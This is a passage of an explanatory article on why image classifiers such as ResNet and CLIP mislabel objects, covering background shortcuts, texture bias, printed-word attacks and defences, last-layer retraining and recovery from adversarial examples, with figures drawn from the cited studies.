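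After an error has appeared, poison forensics tries to trace it back to the malicious training pictures. Without assumptions about the attack, however, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data, a limit that Vassilev and colleagues attribute to work by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues. The training procedure treats a yellow square that always appears with the label "fish" as the same kind of evidence as water that nearly always does. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and search for the pictures that carry it. If an accidental cue is stronger than the planted one, the search could remove the wrong pictures.

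## When the surroundings decide the label

A network can also label a cat as a fish when nobody has altered the picture or the training data. This could happen with the tench, a freshwater fish that has its own ImageNet class. Many pictures in that class show an angler holding up the fish, so hands help to predict the label "tench".

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a convolutional network that computes a logit for every class from each small patch of a picture separately. The patches are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. BagNet then averages the logits over all patches, regardless of their position. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. The patches that most raised the logit for tench, a fish, often showed fingers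 in front of a greenish background.

They didn't test cats, so it is only a prediction that the network would call a cat a tench if someone held it up in the same way. Part of the prediction follows from BagNet's design, because a patch of fingers adds the same amount to the tench logit whatever the fingers are holding. The rest depends on how much the other patches raise the cat logit relative to the tench logit. Suppose the cat fills 40% of the patches, each raising cat relative to tench by 5, and each finger patch raises tench relative to cat by 15. If fingers fill 10% of the patches, cat's average margin over tench is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the label is cat. If they fill 15%, the margin is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25 and the label is tench.

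Ordinary networks also combine information from distant parts of a picture, so their evidence for a class isn't simply the sum of the evidence from each patch. But they depend on many of the same patches as BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge masked the patches that mattered most to BagNet, four ordinary networks also became less confident, VGG-16 most of all.

### Background, companions and texture

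A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. In a photo of a tench, the green riverbank is a background cue and the angler's hand is a co-occurring object. Texture, the repeating pattern of a surface, is a less clear case because a cat's fur is part of the cat. It acts as a shortcut when it decides the label regardless of the animal's shape. These cues need different tests because an experimenter can replace a riverbank or remove a hand without changing the animal, but has to change the animal itself to change its fur.

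A network doesn't necessarily use every cue that predicts the label. Brendel and Bethge note that BagNet mostly ignored the forest behind a deer, although forests and deer often appear together.

### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured the influence of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The photographs were grouped into nine broad classes, including fish and carnivores, with 450 test pictures each. Pasting leaves rough edges that could also cause errors, so the paper compared objects pasted onto a background from their own class with objects pasted onto a background from a random class, since both sets have the same rough edges. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks.

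| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The class of the background accounts for 6.0 points of accuracy in the ImageNet network and 14.3 in the other. Across all the designs tested, the range was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Neither ImageNet's finer classes nor the amount of data explained much of this difference. In the control, pasting an object onto a background from its own class lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 13.9 points, more than twice the effect of a mismatched background. Without this control, a direct comparison between the original photographs and random backgrounds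 would have overstated the effect of the background's class as 19.9 points.

The worst backgrounds cause many more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This figure comes from a search over many backgrounds, so it is closer to an attack's success rate than to an ordinary error rate. But some backgrounds worked on a wide range of objects. One taken from an insect picture made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

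Networks trained on the unedited photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of them correctly, while the background caused an error in only about 3%. The 35% is probably too high. A photograph counted as needing its background if the network failed on the pasted version, and rough edges caused some of those failures.

Training on random backgrounds makes the background useless as a cue. In a test with a smaller training set, this raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5% but lowered it on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a newer version that moves and rescales the cut-out objects, fills the holes they leave with generated scenery, and trains on new combinations.

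All these accuracies are averages over nine classes, so they don't show how often a watery background turns a carnivore into a fish.

### Objects that don't belong

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, studied how one object in a picture affects the detection of others. They used object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a living room and moved it around. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Elsewhere in the room, it missed a cup and labelled a chair a couch.

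They then measured how often a pasted object changed the detector's output for the original objects in 29 pictures. By a fairly loose criterion, this happened at 20.6% of the positions. When the pasted object covered none of the others, the figure fell to 4.5%. Most of the effect therefore came from covering part of an original object, but the output sometimes changed even for objects in full view.

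One of their examples starts with a partly visible cat that a detector labelled a zebra. The cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout:

| Change to the picture | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Zebra |
| Everything outside the cat's box set to zero | Zebra |
| Everything except the cat set to zero | Cat |
| The cat alone in its box, with random noise outside the box | Dog |

A detector can make this error because it computes the label from a rectangle that includes the animal's surroundings, and because each feature in that rectangle also depends on pixels outside it. The example shows that surroundings can decide a cat's label, but it involves only one picture and one detector, and the cat was partly hidden.

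Some newer detectors, such as Grounding DINO, take the names of objects as text. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to insert objects into street scenes instead of pasting them in. Grounding DINO missed objects much more often in some parts of a scene than in others, even when the inserted object was always a robot. It missed these objects rather than mislabeling them, but the results suggest that an object's position still matters.

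### Cues that are enough on their own

A more direct test of a shortcut is to show the network the cue without the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues they call harmful, meaning ones that could produce the label without the object.

The search relies on a logit being a sum. For the class "hummingbird", it multiplied each feature value by its hummingbird weight and compared these products across the training pictures of hummingbirds. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions in which data vary together, then split the variable part of the logit into separate contributions. One contribution was high for pictures with a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of these pictures.

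A researcher inspected ten contributions for each class, looking at the five training pictures in which each contribution was highest and a picture generated to increase it. After about 13 hours of inspection and a check by a second person, the team had identified 322 harmful cues in 233 classes. They used an adversarially trained network because pictures generated from an ordinary one would look like noise.

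They then found real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The team kept only photographs that all four networks got wrong, so these examples show that the error occurs in real photographs but not how often.

A cue can also override an object that is in the picture. "Bee" is an ImageNet class, but the networks labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds. Water jets appear in training pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, and the networks labelled many fountains as fireboats. If water were a similar cue for fish, a network might label a cat beside a pond as a fish. It might even give that label to an empty pond, just as these networks label the empty feeder as a hummingbird.

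For a larger test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. The score is the chance that a network gives the class a higher probability when a picture shows the class than when a picture shows only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Network | Score |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained first on about 21,000 classes | 0.910 |
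| ConvNeXt-L, trained first as a CLIP model | 0.879 |
| ViT-L, trained first as a CLIP model | 0.912 |

Training on 21,000 classes probably helps because feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first network because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks mislabelled, and one of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt. They also reduced the problem without retraining by removing the cue's positive contribution from the logit. This raised the first network's score to 0.819 and the adversarially trained network's from 0.630 to 0.763. It lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 0.6 points and left the first network's unchanged.

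### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes. In their best-known example, a tabby cat has an elephant's skin. People still see a cat, but a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

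The full test had 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and of these, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. When they retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, it chose the shape 81% of the time. ResNet-50's preference for texture therefore came largely from its training pictures rather than the design of the network.

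Many researchers took these results to mean that convolutional networks recognise texture rather than shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, with three criticisms of the test. First, the transferred "texture" also includes colours and pieces of outline. Second, it covers the whole picture, including the background, so a network that averages over positions receives much more evidence for the texture than for the shape. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The second criticism has independent support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background alone makes networks choose the shape more often, although the object's shape stays the same.

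Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb the overall shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid disturbed local shape as well. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that keeps edges. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

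| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the older ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or an eye. Modern training roughly halves the loss, and CLIP nearly matches people. But the filter left about half of the fine detail in place, while shuffling removed roughly 80% of the shape information by the team's own measures and added false edges between the pieces. Part of the difference between 28% and 80% may therefore reflect how much of each cue the experimenters removed.

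*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the 2018 pictures are hard to read, which is a more basic problem. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, people's agreement was 0.29 when naming the texture and 0.73 when naming the shape. When networks could answer with any ImageNet class, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. A ratio of shape answers to texture answers hides this, because 8% against 2% gives the same ratio as 80% against 20%.

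Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 pictures, each showing a clear shape or a clear texture. On these, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. The new pictures show how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which one determines the label when they conflict, so they don't settle what would happen to the cat with elephant skin. They also use different classes for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so some of the result may depend on which classes are easier to recognise.

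The cat with elephant skin and the many cases like it are still real errors, but later work undermines the general rule that convolutional networks prefer texture. A safer reading is that older networks depend heavily on small details, which can be texture or local shape. A cat-shaped animal covered in fish scales would be a natural test, but none of these experiments includes one.

### CLIP and models that answer in words

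CLIP came close to human results on shape, but those experiments didn't test whether backgrounds affect its labels. The CounterAnimal collection was made to test this. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the collection, describes it as photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into those with a typical background and those with an unusual one, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models did reasonably well on the typical photographs and significantly worse on the unusual ones.

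*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background alone cannot explain this gap. The objection is reasonable because the two groups contain different photographs, and a polar bear on grass may also be farther away, partly hidden or in an odd pose. Pasting the same animal onto different backgrounds avoids this problem but brings back the unnatural edges. Waterbirds is a widely used collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes another test for CLIP, which puts each of 33 classes, including the great white shark, on the same set of water, snow, forest, desert and indoor backgrounds.

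Multimodal language models, which take pictures and answer in words, can report an object that isn't there. *SpurLens* (2025) tested how much misleading cues contribute to this by comparing pictures with and without strong cues for an object, none of which contained the object itself. On everyday scenes from the COCO collection, the models reported the absent object at least 5 times as often when the cues were present, and on ImageNet at least 18 times as often. In one example, a bird feeder led a model to report a bird that wasn't there, much as feeders led the older classifiers to answer "hummingbird".

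These ratios show that larger models trained on text still use such cues, but they don't measure how common the errors are. A rise from 0.1% to 1.8% is 18-fold, and so is a rise from 5% to 90%. Naming an extra object is also a different error from replacing the correct one, as it is in attacks on such models.

### When the background is good evidence

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the background can help a detector when an object is small or partly hidden, and Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, so using it isn't a mistake in itself. A calculation with invented numbers shows when the background should decide the label.

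Suppose a collection of water scenes has 19 fish for every cat, and one photograph shows a blurred animal whose appearance is 10 times as likely for a cat as for a fish. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds before looking at the animal by the strength of the new evidence. The odds of fish to cat are 19 × 1/10, or 1.9 to 1, so the probability of a fish is about 66%. "Fish" is therefore more likely to be right, even though the animal looks more like a cat.

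In logits, the appearance adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the cat-minus-fish margin, and the water subtracts ln 19, or 2.94, which leaves a margin of −0.64. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

| Fish per cat in water scenes | Appearance favours cat by | Odds | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 for fish | Fish |
| 19 | 100 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 for cat | Cat |
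| 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 for cat | Cat |

The second row is a clearer photograph from the same collection. The water is still evidence for fish, but it is no longer enough to make fish the more likely label. A network that calls this animal a fish is wrong because it gives the water too much weight. It could do this by counting the same evidence twice. If it has separate features for ripples and reflections, and each subtracts 2.94, it will in effect use odds of 361 to 1 for fish. It will then label the clear cat a fish, at odds of 3.6 to 1.

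In the third row, the photographs come from somewhere else, such as a harbour where cats are as common as fish. The old rule, which was right for the original photographs, would still label the blurred animal "fish" and would be wrong about 91% of the time. Someone who knew the new proportions of cats and fish could correct the rule by adding 2.94 to the cat margin in water scenes. Without those proportions, even a perfect model of the old photographs would make the same error.

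One can start to tell the two cases apart by testing the network on new photographs from the same source as its training data. Among those that show water and get a 66% probability of fish, about 66% should be fish. If most of them show cats, the model has overweighted the water. If the probabilities are accurate for these photographs but wrong for those from the harbour, the population has changed. A network can have both problems. This check requires knowing to look at water. When nobody knows that in advance, automated searches for groups of pictures that the network often misclassifies can help.

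Several of the experiments deliberately change the population of images, using random backgrounds or the unusual ones in CounterAnimal, so that a background that used to be informative becomes useless or misleading. Even an ideal classifier trained on ordinary photographs would lose some accuracy on these images, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a model is flawed. The drop is stronger evidence of a flaw when the object is plain to see. Xiao and colleagues note that people can recognise the main object in most ImageNet pictures, so a model gives the background far too much weight when an insect background overrides half of all other objects.

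The same distinction applies to the feeder examples. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include a bird feeder, so a classifier that must choose one of them may have no better label for an empty feeder than "hummingbird". The classes do include "bee", so the correct label is available when the photo shows a bee on the feeder.

How often two things appear together in a training set also depends on what people choose to photograph. In anglers' pictures, a hand is good evidence for a tench, but an underwater camera would film the same fish without hands. A pet owner's album would contain many hands holding cats and perhaps no tench.

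## How a model can recognise both classes and still choose the wrong one

A network that labels a cat beside a pond as a fish may still have detected the cat. The label shows only which class had the highest logit, and strong evidence for fish can put cat second even when the evidence for cat is also strong. Whether the network "recognised" the cat depends on the meaning of the word, which people use in at least four ways.

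| Meaning | What has to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The network labels ordinary pictures of cats correctly | Count the correct labels in a test set |
| Score | The cat logit is high for this picture | Read the logit |
| Information | A hidden layer's values are enough to tell that the picture shows a cat | Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those values as its input |
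| Use | That information affects the network's answer | Change or remove it and see whether the logits change |

Claims that a network recognises cats usually rest on accuracy, which is an average over many pictures and guarantees nothing about a particular one.

### A toy model of a cat beside water

Suppose a network's last layer has three cues, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The cat weights are 2 for fur, −1 for scales and 0 for water. The fish weights are 0 for fur, 2 for scales and 3 for water. The last column of the table shows the effect of reducing the fish weight on water from 3 to 1.

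| Picture | Cat logit | Fish logit | Label | Label with a water weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 2 | 0 | Cat, 88% | Cat, 88% |
| Fish out of water | −1 | 2 | Fish, 95% | Fish, 95% |
| Fish in water | −1 | 5 | Fish, 99.8% | Fish, 98% |
| Cat by water | 2 | 3 | Fish, 73% | Cat, 73% |

The model classifies the indoor cat and both fish correctly. When the cat is beside water, the cat logit is still 2, but the water adds 3 to the fish logit. Softmax calculates each probability from both logits, so the probability of cat falls from 88% to 27% even though the evidence for a cat hasn't weakened.

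The model recognises this cat in all four senses and still labels it wrongly. It is accurate on ordinary cats, the cat score is as high as usual, and the fur cue is present in the layer. Removing that cue would lower the cat logit to 0 and raise the probability of fish from 73% to 95%, so the model also uses it. The model chooses fish because the water affects the result more than the fur does.

Reducing the weight on water corrects the label and barely worsens the results for fish in water. However, the model would still label an empty pond "fish", at 73% instead of 95%, because the image contains no other cue for either class.

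The network can also produce the same wrong label because it missed a cue at an earlier stage. If the cat is wet and the network fails to detect its fur, the fur cue is 0, and changing the cue's weight makes no difference. Someone who sees only the label can't tell whether a cue was missing or outweighed, although fixing a missing cue requires better features and fixing an outweighed one requires only better weights.

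### Two objects and one answer

The toy model can also fail on the earlier hard case of a cat photographed beside a real fish. If the two are on a kitchen table, the fur and scales give cat a logit of 1 and fish a logit of 2, so the model labels the picture "fish" even if the dataset lists it under "cat".

Allowing the model to give several answers helps when two objects compete for one label, but it doesn't correct a cue with too much weight. If the model reported every class with a logit above 0.5, it would correctly name both animals on the table. It would also report both a cat and a fish for the cat by water, where there is no fish.

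Many ImageNet pictures have several valid labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier checks of the validation set. Shankar and colleagues found more than one valid label for roughly 20% of the pictures they examined, and Tsipras and colleagues found objects from several classes in 20%. Beyer and colleagues relabelled the same pictures by having models propose classes and people check them.

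Vasudevan and colleagues then examined every remaining mistake of a vision transformer with 3 billion weights, which matched ImageNet's single label 89.5% of the time. On 20,000 validation pictures for which earlier reviewers had listed all the acceptable labels they found, the model made 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers went through them and decided that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the dataset's own labels. That left 378 mistakes, which the reviewers sorted by type:

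| Type of mistake | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% |
| Naming a similar class because the object has no class of its own, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% |
| Misjudging an untypical example of a class | 7.9% |

They rated 40.7% of the mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong.

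The errors caused by spurious correlations are the most similar to the example of the cat by water. In one, the model labelled a picture of a desk, a monitor and a mouse "desktop computer", although no computer was visible. In another, it labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. The ten most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was outdoors or upright.

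The 13.8% amounts to about 52 pictures out of 20,000, so mistakes of this kind were already rare for a strong model in 2022. But the count is limited because the reviewers judged the cause by looking at the pictures, without testing which cues the model had used, and because ImageNet shows most objects in their usual settings, where misleading backgrounds are rare. The reviewers found no pair of classes that the model confused often. Most confused pairs occurred once or twice, and the most common, such as two kinds of green lizard, occurred five times each.

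Duplicate pictures in the dataset show how far a single-label test can understate what a network recognises. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation pictures that are also in the training set, each with a different label there. A ResNet-50 gave the expected test label for 26.9% of these pictures, but it gave an acceptable label for 80.1% of those that had a full list of acceptable labels. When the team removed the duplicates from the training set and retrained the network, the figures rose to 40.2% and 82.1%. Training on the duplicates had mostly changed which of two acceptable labels the network ranked first. Of the 331 duplicate training labels that the team could check, 219 were valid descriptions of the picture.

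### Good features with bad weights

Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, poses nearly the same problem as the toy model. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, the two groups whose background matches the bird have 3,498 and 1,057 pictures, while the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56. A network could therefore label 95% of the training pictures correctly from the background alone.

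Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of this collection, then tested each network on the usual backgrounds and on plain grey ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the combinations of bird and background.

| Training pictures | Tested on land and water | Tested on grey |
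|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on Waterbirds without any mismatched pictures, and it mislabelled most pictures in its worst group. On grey backgrounds, it was almost as good as the network trained on grey alone, so it could tell the birds apart, but the background had more influence on its labels. The network in the last row, which was trained only on grey, also did badly on real scenery, so part of the drop can come from unfamiliar backgrounds rather than a learned link between water and waterbirds.

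Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a whole picture are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the logits for the background alone. The toy model's logits are likewise a sum of separate contributions, so it is a better guide to this case than you might expect from such a simple model.

If the bird features are good and only their weights are bad, new weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the class weights, kept every earlier layer fixed and trained new class weights on a small set in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that adjusts the whole network. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average counts each group by its share of the training data, where the background does predict the bird, so a network that relies less on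 the background loses some useful evidence.

The same repair worked on portraits where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. New class weights raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Either the bird or the background can mislead a network, depending on which one it is trained to name. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task and trained a network to name the background instead of the bird, the bird became the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds present and 93.1% without them.

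The Waterbirds results may not generalise far. The networks had first trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, so the good features may come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results for networks that started from random weights, though on simpler pictures. The repair also requires someone to know which cue is misleading and to collect pictures in which it doesn't predict the class.

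Sometimes the features themselves are a large part of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the class weights in ResNet-50 and tested it on Geirhos and colleagues' shape-versus-texture test. Training the new weights on pictures redrawn in the styles of paintings raised the share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised the share from 21.4% to 81.4%, so new class weights alone achieved only about a fifth of that gain.

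In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading cues. This is plausible, because new weights learned from a small sample can still favour these cues, and one feature may respond to both the object and its surroundings.

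### A printed word beside the object

In a test similar to the hard case of the "fish" tag mentioned earlier, Gabriel Goh and colleagues taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple in 2021, and CLIP's label changed from "Granny Smith" to "iPod". Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that CLIP gave this answer with near certainty. Changing the label this way requires no gradients or access to the network.

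Text in an image often describes its subject. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". A written label can therefore activate the same unit as the object it names.

Stanislav Fort measured how much such words affect CLIP's answers, in an experiment that the same issue of the newsletter describes. When he added a handwritten label with the correct class name to every CIFAR-10 test picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Imperceptible pixel changes could still make CLIP answer wrongly despite the correct label, and adding a fresh copy of the label then restored the right answer. Fort could keep alternating between the two changes, and CLIP's answer depended on which he had made last.

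Shah objected to saying that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod. The user had asked CLIP to choose among single class names, none of which described an apple with a note on it. After publication, a reader pointed him to demonstrations in which better text prompts greatly reduced the error. Shah took this as evidence that CLIP registered the apple.

Some invented numbers show how a prompt can have this effect. Suppose a picture shows a cat wearing a tag that reads "fish", so the picture's vector, which has length 1, has a component of 0.6 in a "cat" direction and 0.8 in a perpendicular "fish" direction. The table gives the cosine similarity between each picture and three sentences. The vector of the last sentence lies halfway between the two directions.

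| Sentence | Cat with a "fish" tag | Fish alone |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a cat" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "A photo of a fish" | 0.80 | 1 |
| "A cat with a tag that reads fish" | 0.99 | 0.71 |

If the user offers only the first two sentences, CLIP labels the tagged cat a fish. With the third, it picks the right description for the cat and still labels the real fish correctly. Adding the third sentence doesn't change the vector for the cat picture. However, a user who writes that sentence has already seen the tag, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks.

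A stronger test changes the class names in a general way, without describing the tag. *Defense-Prefix*, by Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui, puts one learned token in front of every class name. According to *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), this makes CLIP more robust to printed words without changing the model's own weights. The image network therefore produces the same vector for the tagged picture as before. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that the token raised average accuracy on ImageNet pictures with added words from 57.7% to 70.1%. So for many of the mislabelled pictures, the vector already contained enough information about the object to choose the right class, but comparing it with the ordinary class names gave the wrong one.

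### Disabling the heads that read

Each layer of a vision transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. CLIP computes its answer from the extra vector, and each head determines how much information that vector takes from each patch of the picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that bring information about printed words into it.

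Researchers wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each picture from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained two linear probes on the extra vector after every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly, reaching more than 99% accuracy at the last layer in every CLIP model they tested. The models thus had information about both the object and the word.

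To find the responsible heads, Hufe and colleagues put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to the text. This share was unremarkable for most heads but much higher for a few in the second half of the network. They ranked the heads by this share and disabled them one at a time, keeping a head disabled only if that improved accuracy on pictures with added words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. The final selection never exceeded 10.1% of the heads.

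Disabling these heads raised accuracy on the ImageNet pictures with added words by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing part of the evidence for the word was enough to make the models choose the object in more of the pictures, without any added information about the object, much as cutting the water weight was enough in the toy model.

The heads also respond to text that nobody planted. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model attended more to the patches when a picture contained writing. Ordinary ImageNet pictures that produced a strong response often had a watermark or a copyright notice.

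Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to choose the heads, but Liu and colleagues do it without class labels. In their example, CLIP labels a cat a goose because the word "Goose" is printed over it. They split each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and collect the pictures that activate each feature most. The pictures for an object feature, such as one for Siamese cats, look alike, while those for a word feature show unrelated scenes that have only some lettering in common. If most of a head's features have unrelated pictures, the head probably responds to text. They also measure how strongly the patches with text support each feature.

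In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues stop the extra vector from taking any information from the patches. The table shows some of their results as average accuracy over five CLIP models. The middle column shows accuracy on photographs of objects with written notes on them.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet pictures | Objects with notes | ImageNet pictures with added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
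| Learned token before the class name | 81.4% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by similarity of pictures | 80.5% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by effect of text patches | 81.1% | 75.8% | 76.7% |

Hufe and colleagues had reported 70.7% for their method in the middle column, using more data to select the heads, so the difference in data explains part of the gap between the two approaches. The average loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is small, but one large model lost 2.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by disabling a head only when its output was unusually strong for a picture without text.

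Disabling these heads makes a model worse at reading, which matters if the writing is useful, as on a medicine bottle. Hufe and colleagues also note that many models that answer in words take information from the individual patches as well as from the extra vector. The printed word can still reach those models through the patches. No one has tested either method against an attacker who designs the lettering to get past it. Hufe and colleagues considered such a test infeasible because an attacker can't compute a gradient for the choice of a word.

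### Does an attacked picture still carry its source class?

In the cases so far, the source object is in plain view and something else in the picture competes with it. An adversarial change can also weaken the evidence for the cat while strengthening the evidence for fish. People can still see the cat, so the altered pixels must contain nearly all of the original information about it. A probe in the early layers, which are close to the pixels, will usually still find the cat. It is less clear whether the later layers keep that information.

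Linear probes for simple properties suggest that an attack replaces the properties on which two classes differ and leaves the shared ones alone. If an attack makes a CLIP-based classifier label a lemon as a tomato, the reading from a probe for an oval shape can drop in the last layer while the reading from a probe for a round shape rises, although the round-shape readings hardly change in the first and middle layers. If the attack turns the lemon into a banana, the reading from a probe for yellow stays high throughout, because both fruits are yellow. This evidence is thin, since it covers only a handful of fruit pictures and a probe for roundness may respond to something else that tomatoes have in common.

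In a second approach, the defender tries to recover the original label without examining the hidden layers. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) does this by attacking the altered picture again. Suppose the network labels an altered picture of a cat "fish". Without knowing the original label, the defender follows the gradient that makes "fish" less likely until the label changes, and takes the new label as the original one.

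Attacking an adversarial image again can restore its original label because most attacks stop soon after they cross the decision boundary. On ImageNet, an attack of many small steps first changed the images by an average L2 size of 0.235, but the same kind of attack needed a change of only about 0.001 to switch the label again. For untargeted attacks, Morimoto and colleagues recovered the original label at least 91.1% of the time, across three datasets, seven kinds of attack and three ways of attacking again.

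Targeted attacks are harder to undo. Morimoto and colleagues targeted the class that the network had originally ranked second, third, fourth or fifth. The table shows how often a second attack in one gradient direction recovered the correct ImageNet label.

| First attack | Second-ranked target | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Many small steps | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
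| Carlini-Wagner | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |

The single-step attack has to make a much larger change than the multi-step attack to reach a low-ranked class. For the fifth-ranked target, the average L2 size of the change was 23.6, compared with 0.33 for the multi-step attack. The altered image can then end up far from the original class, with other classes in between.

For a tabby, the classes ranked second to fifth are likely to be other cats or similar animals, and tench might be several hundred places lower, so these results don't show how often the method would recover a cat from "fish". An attacker could also go well past the boundary, for example by requiring a large lead for fish in the Carlini-Wagner loss. The method also needs a separate detector of attacked pictures, because it changes the label of every picture it is given, including unaltered pictures that were labelled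 correctly.

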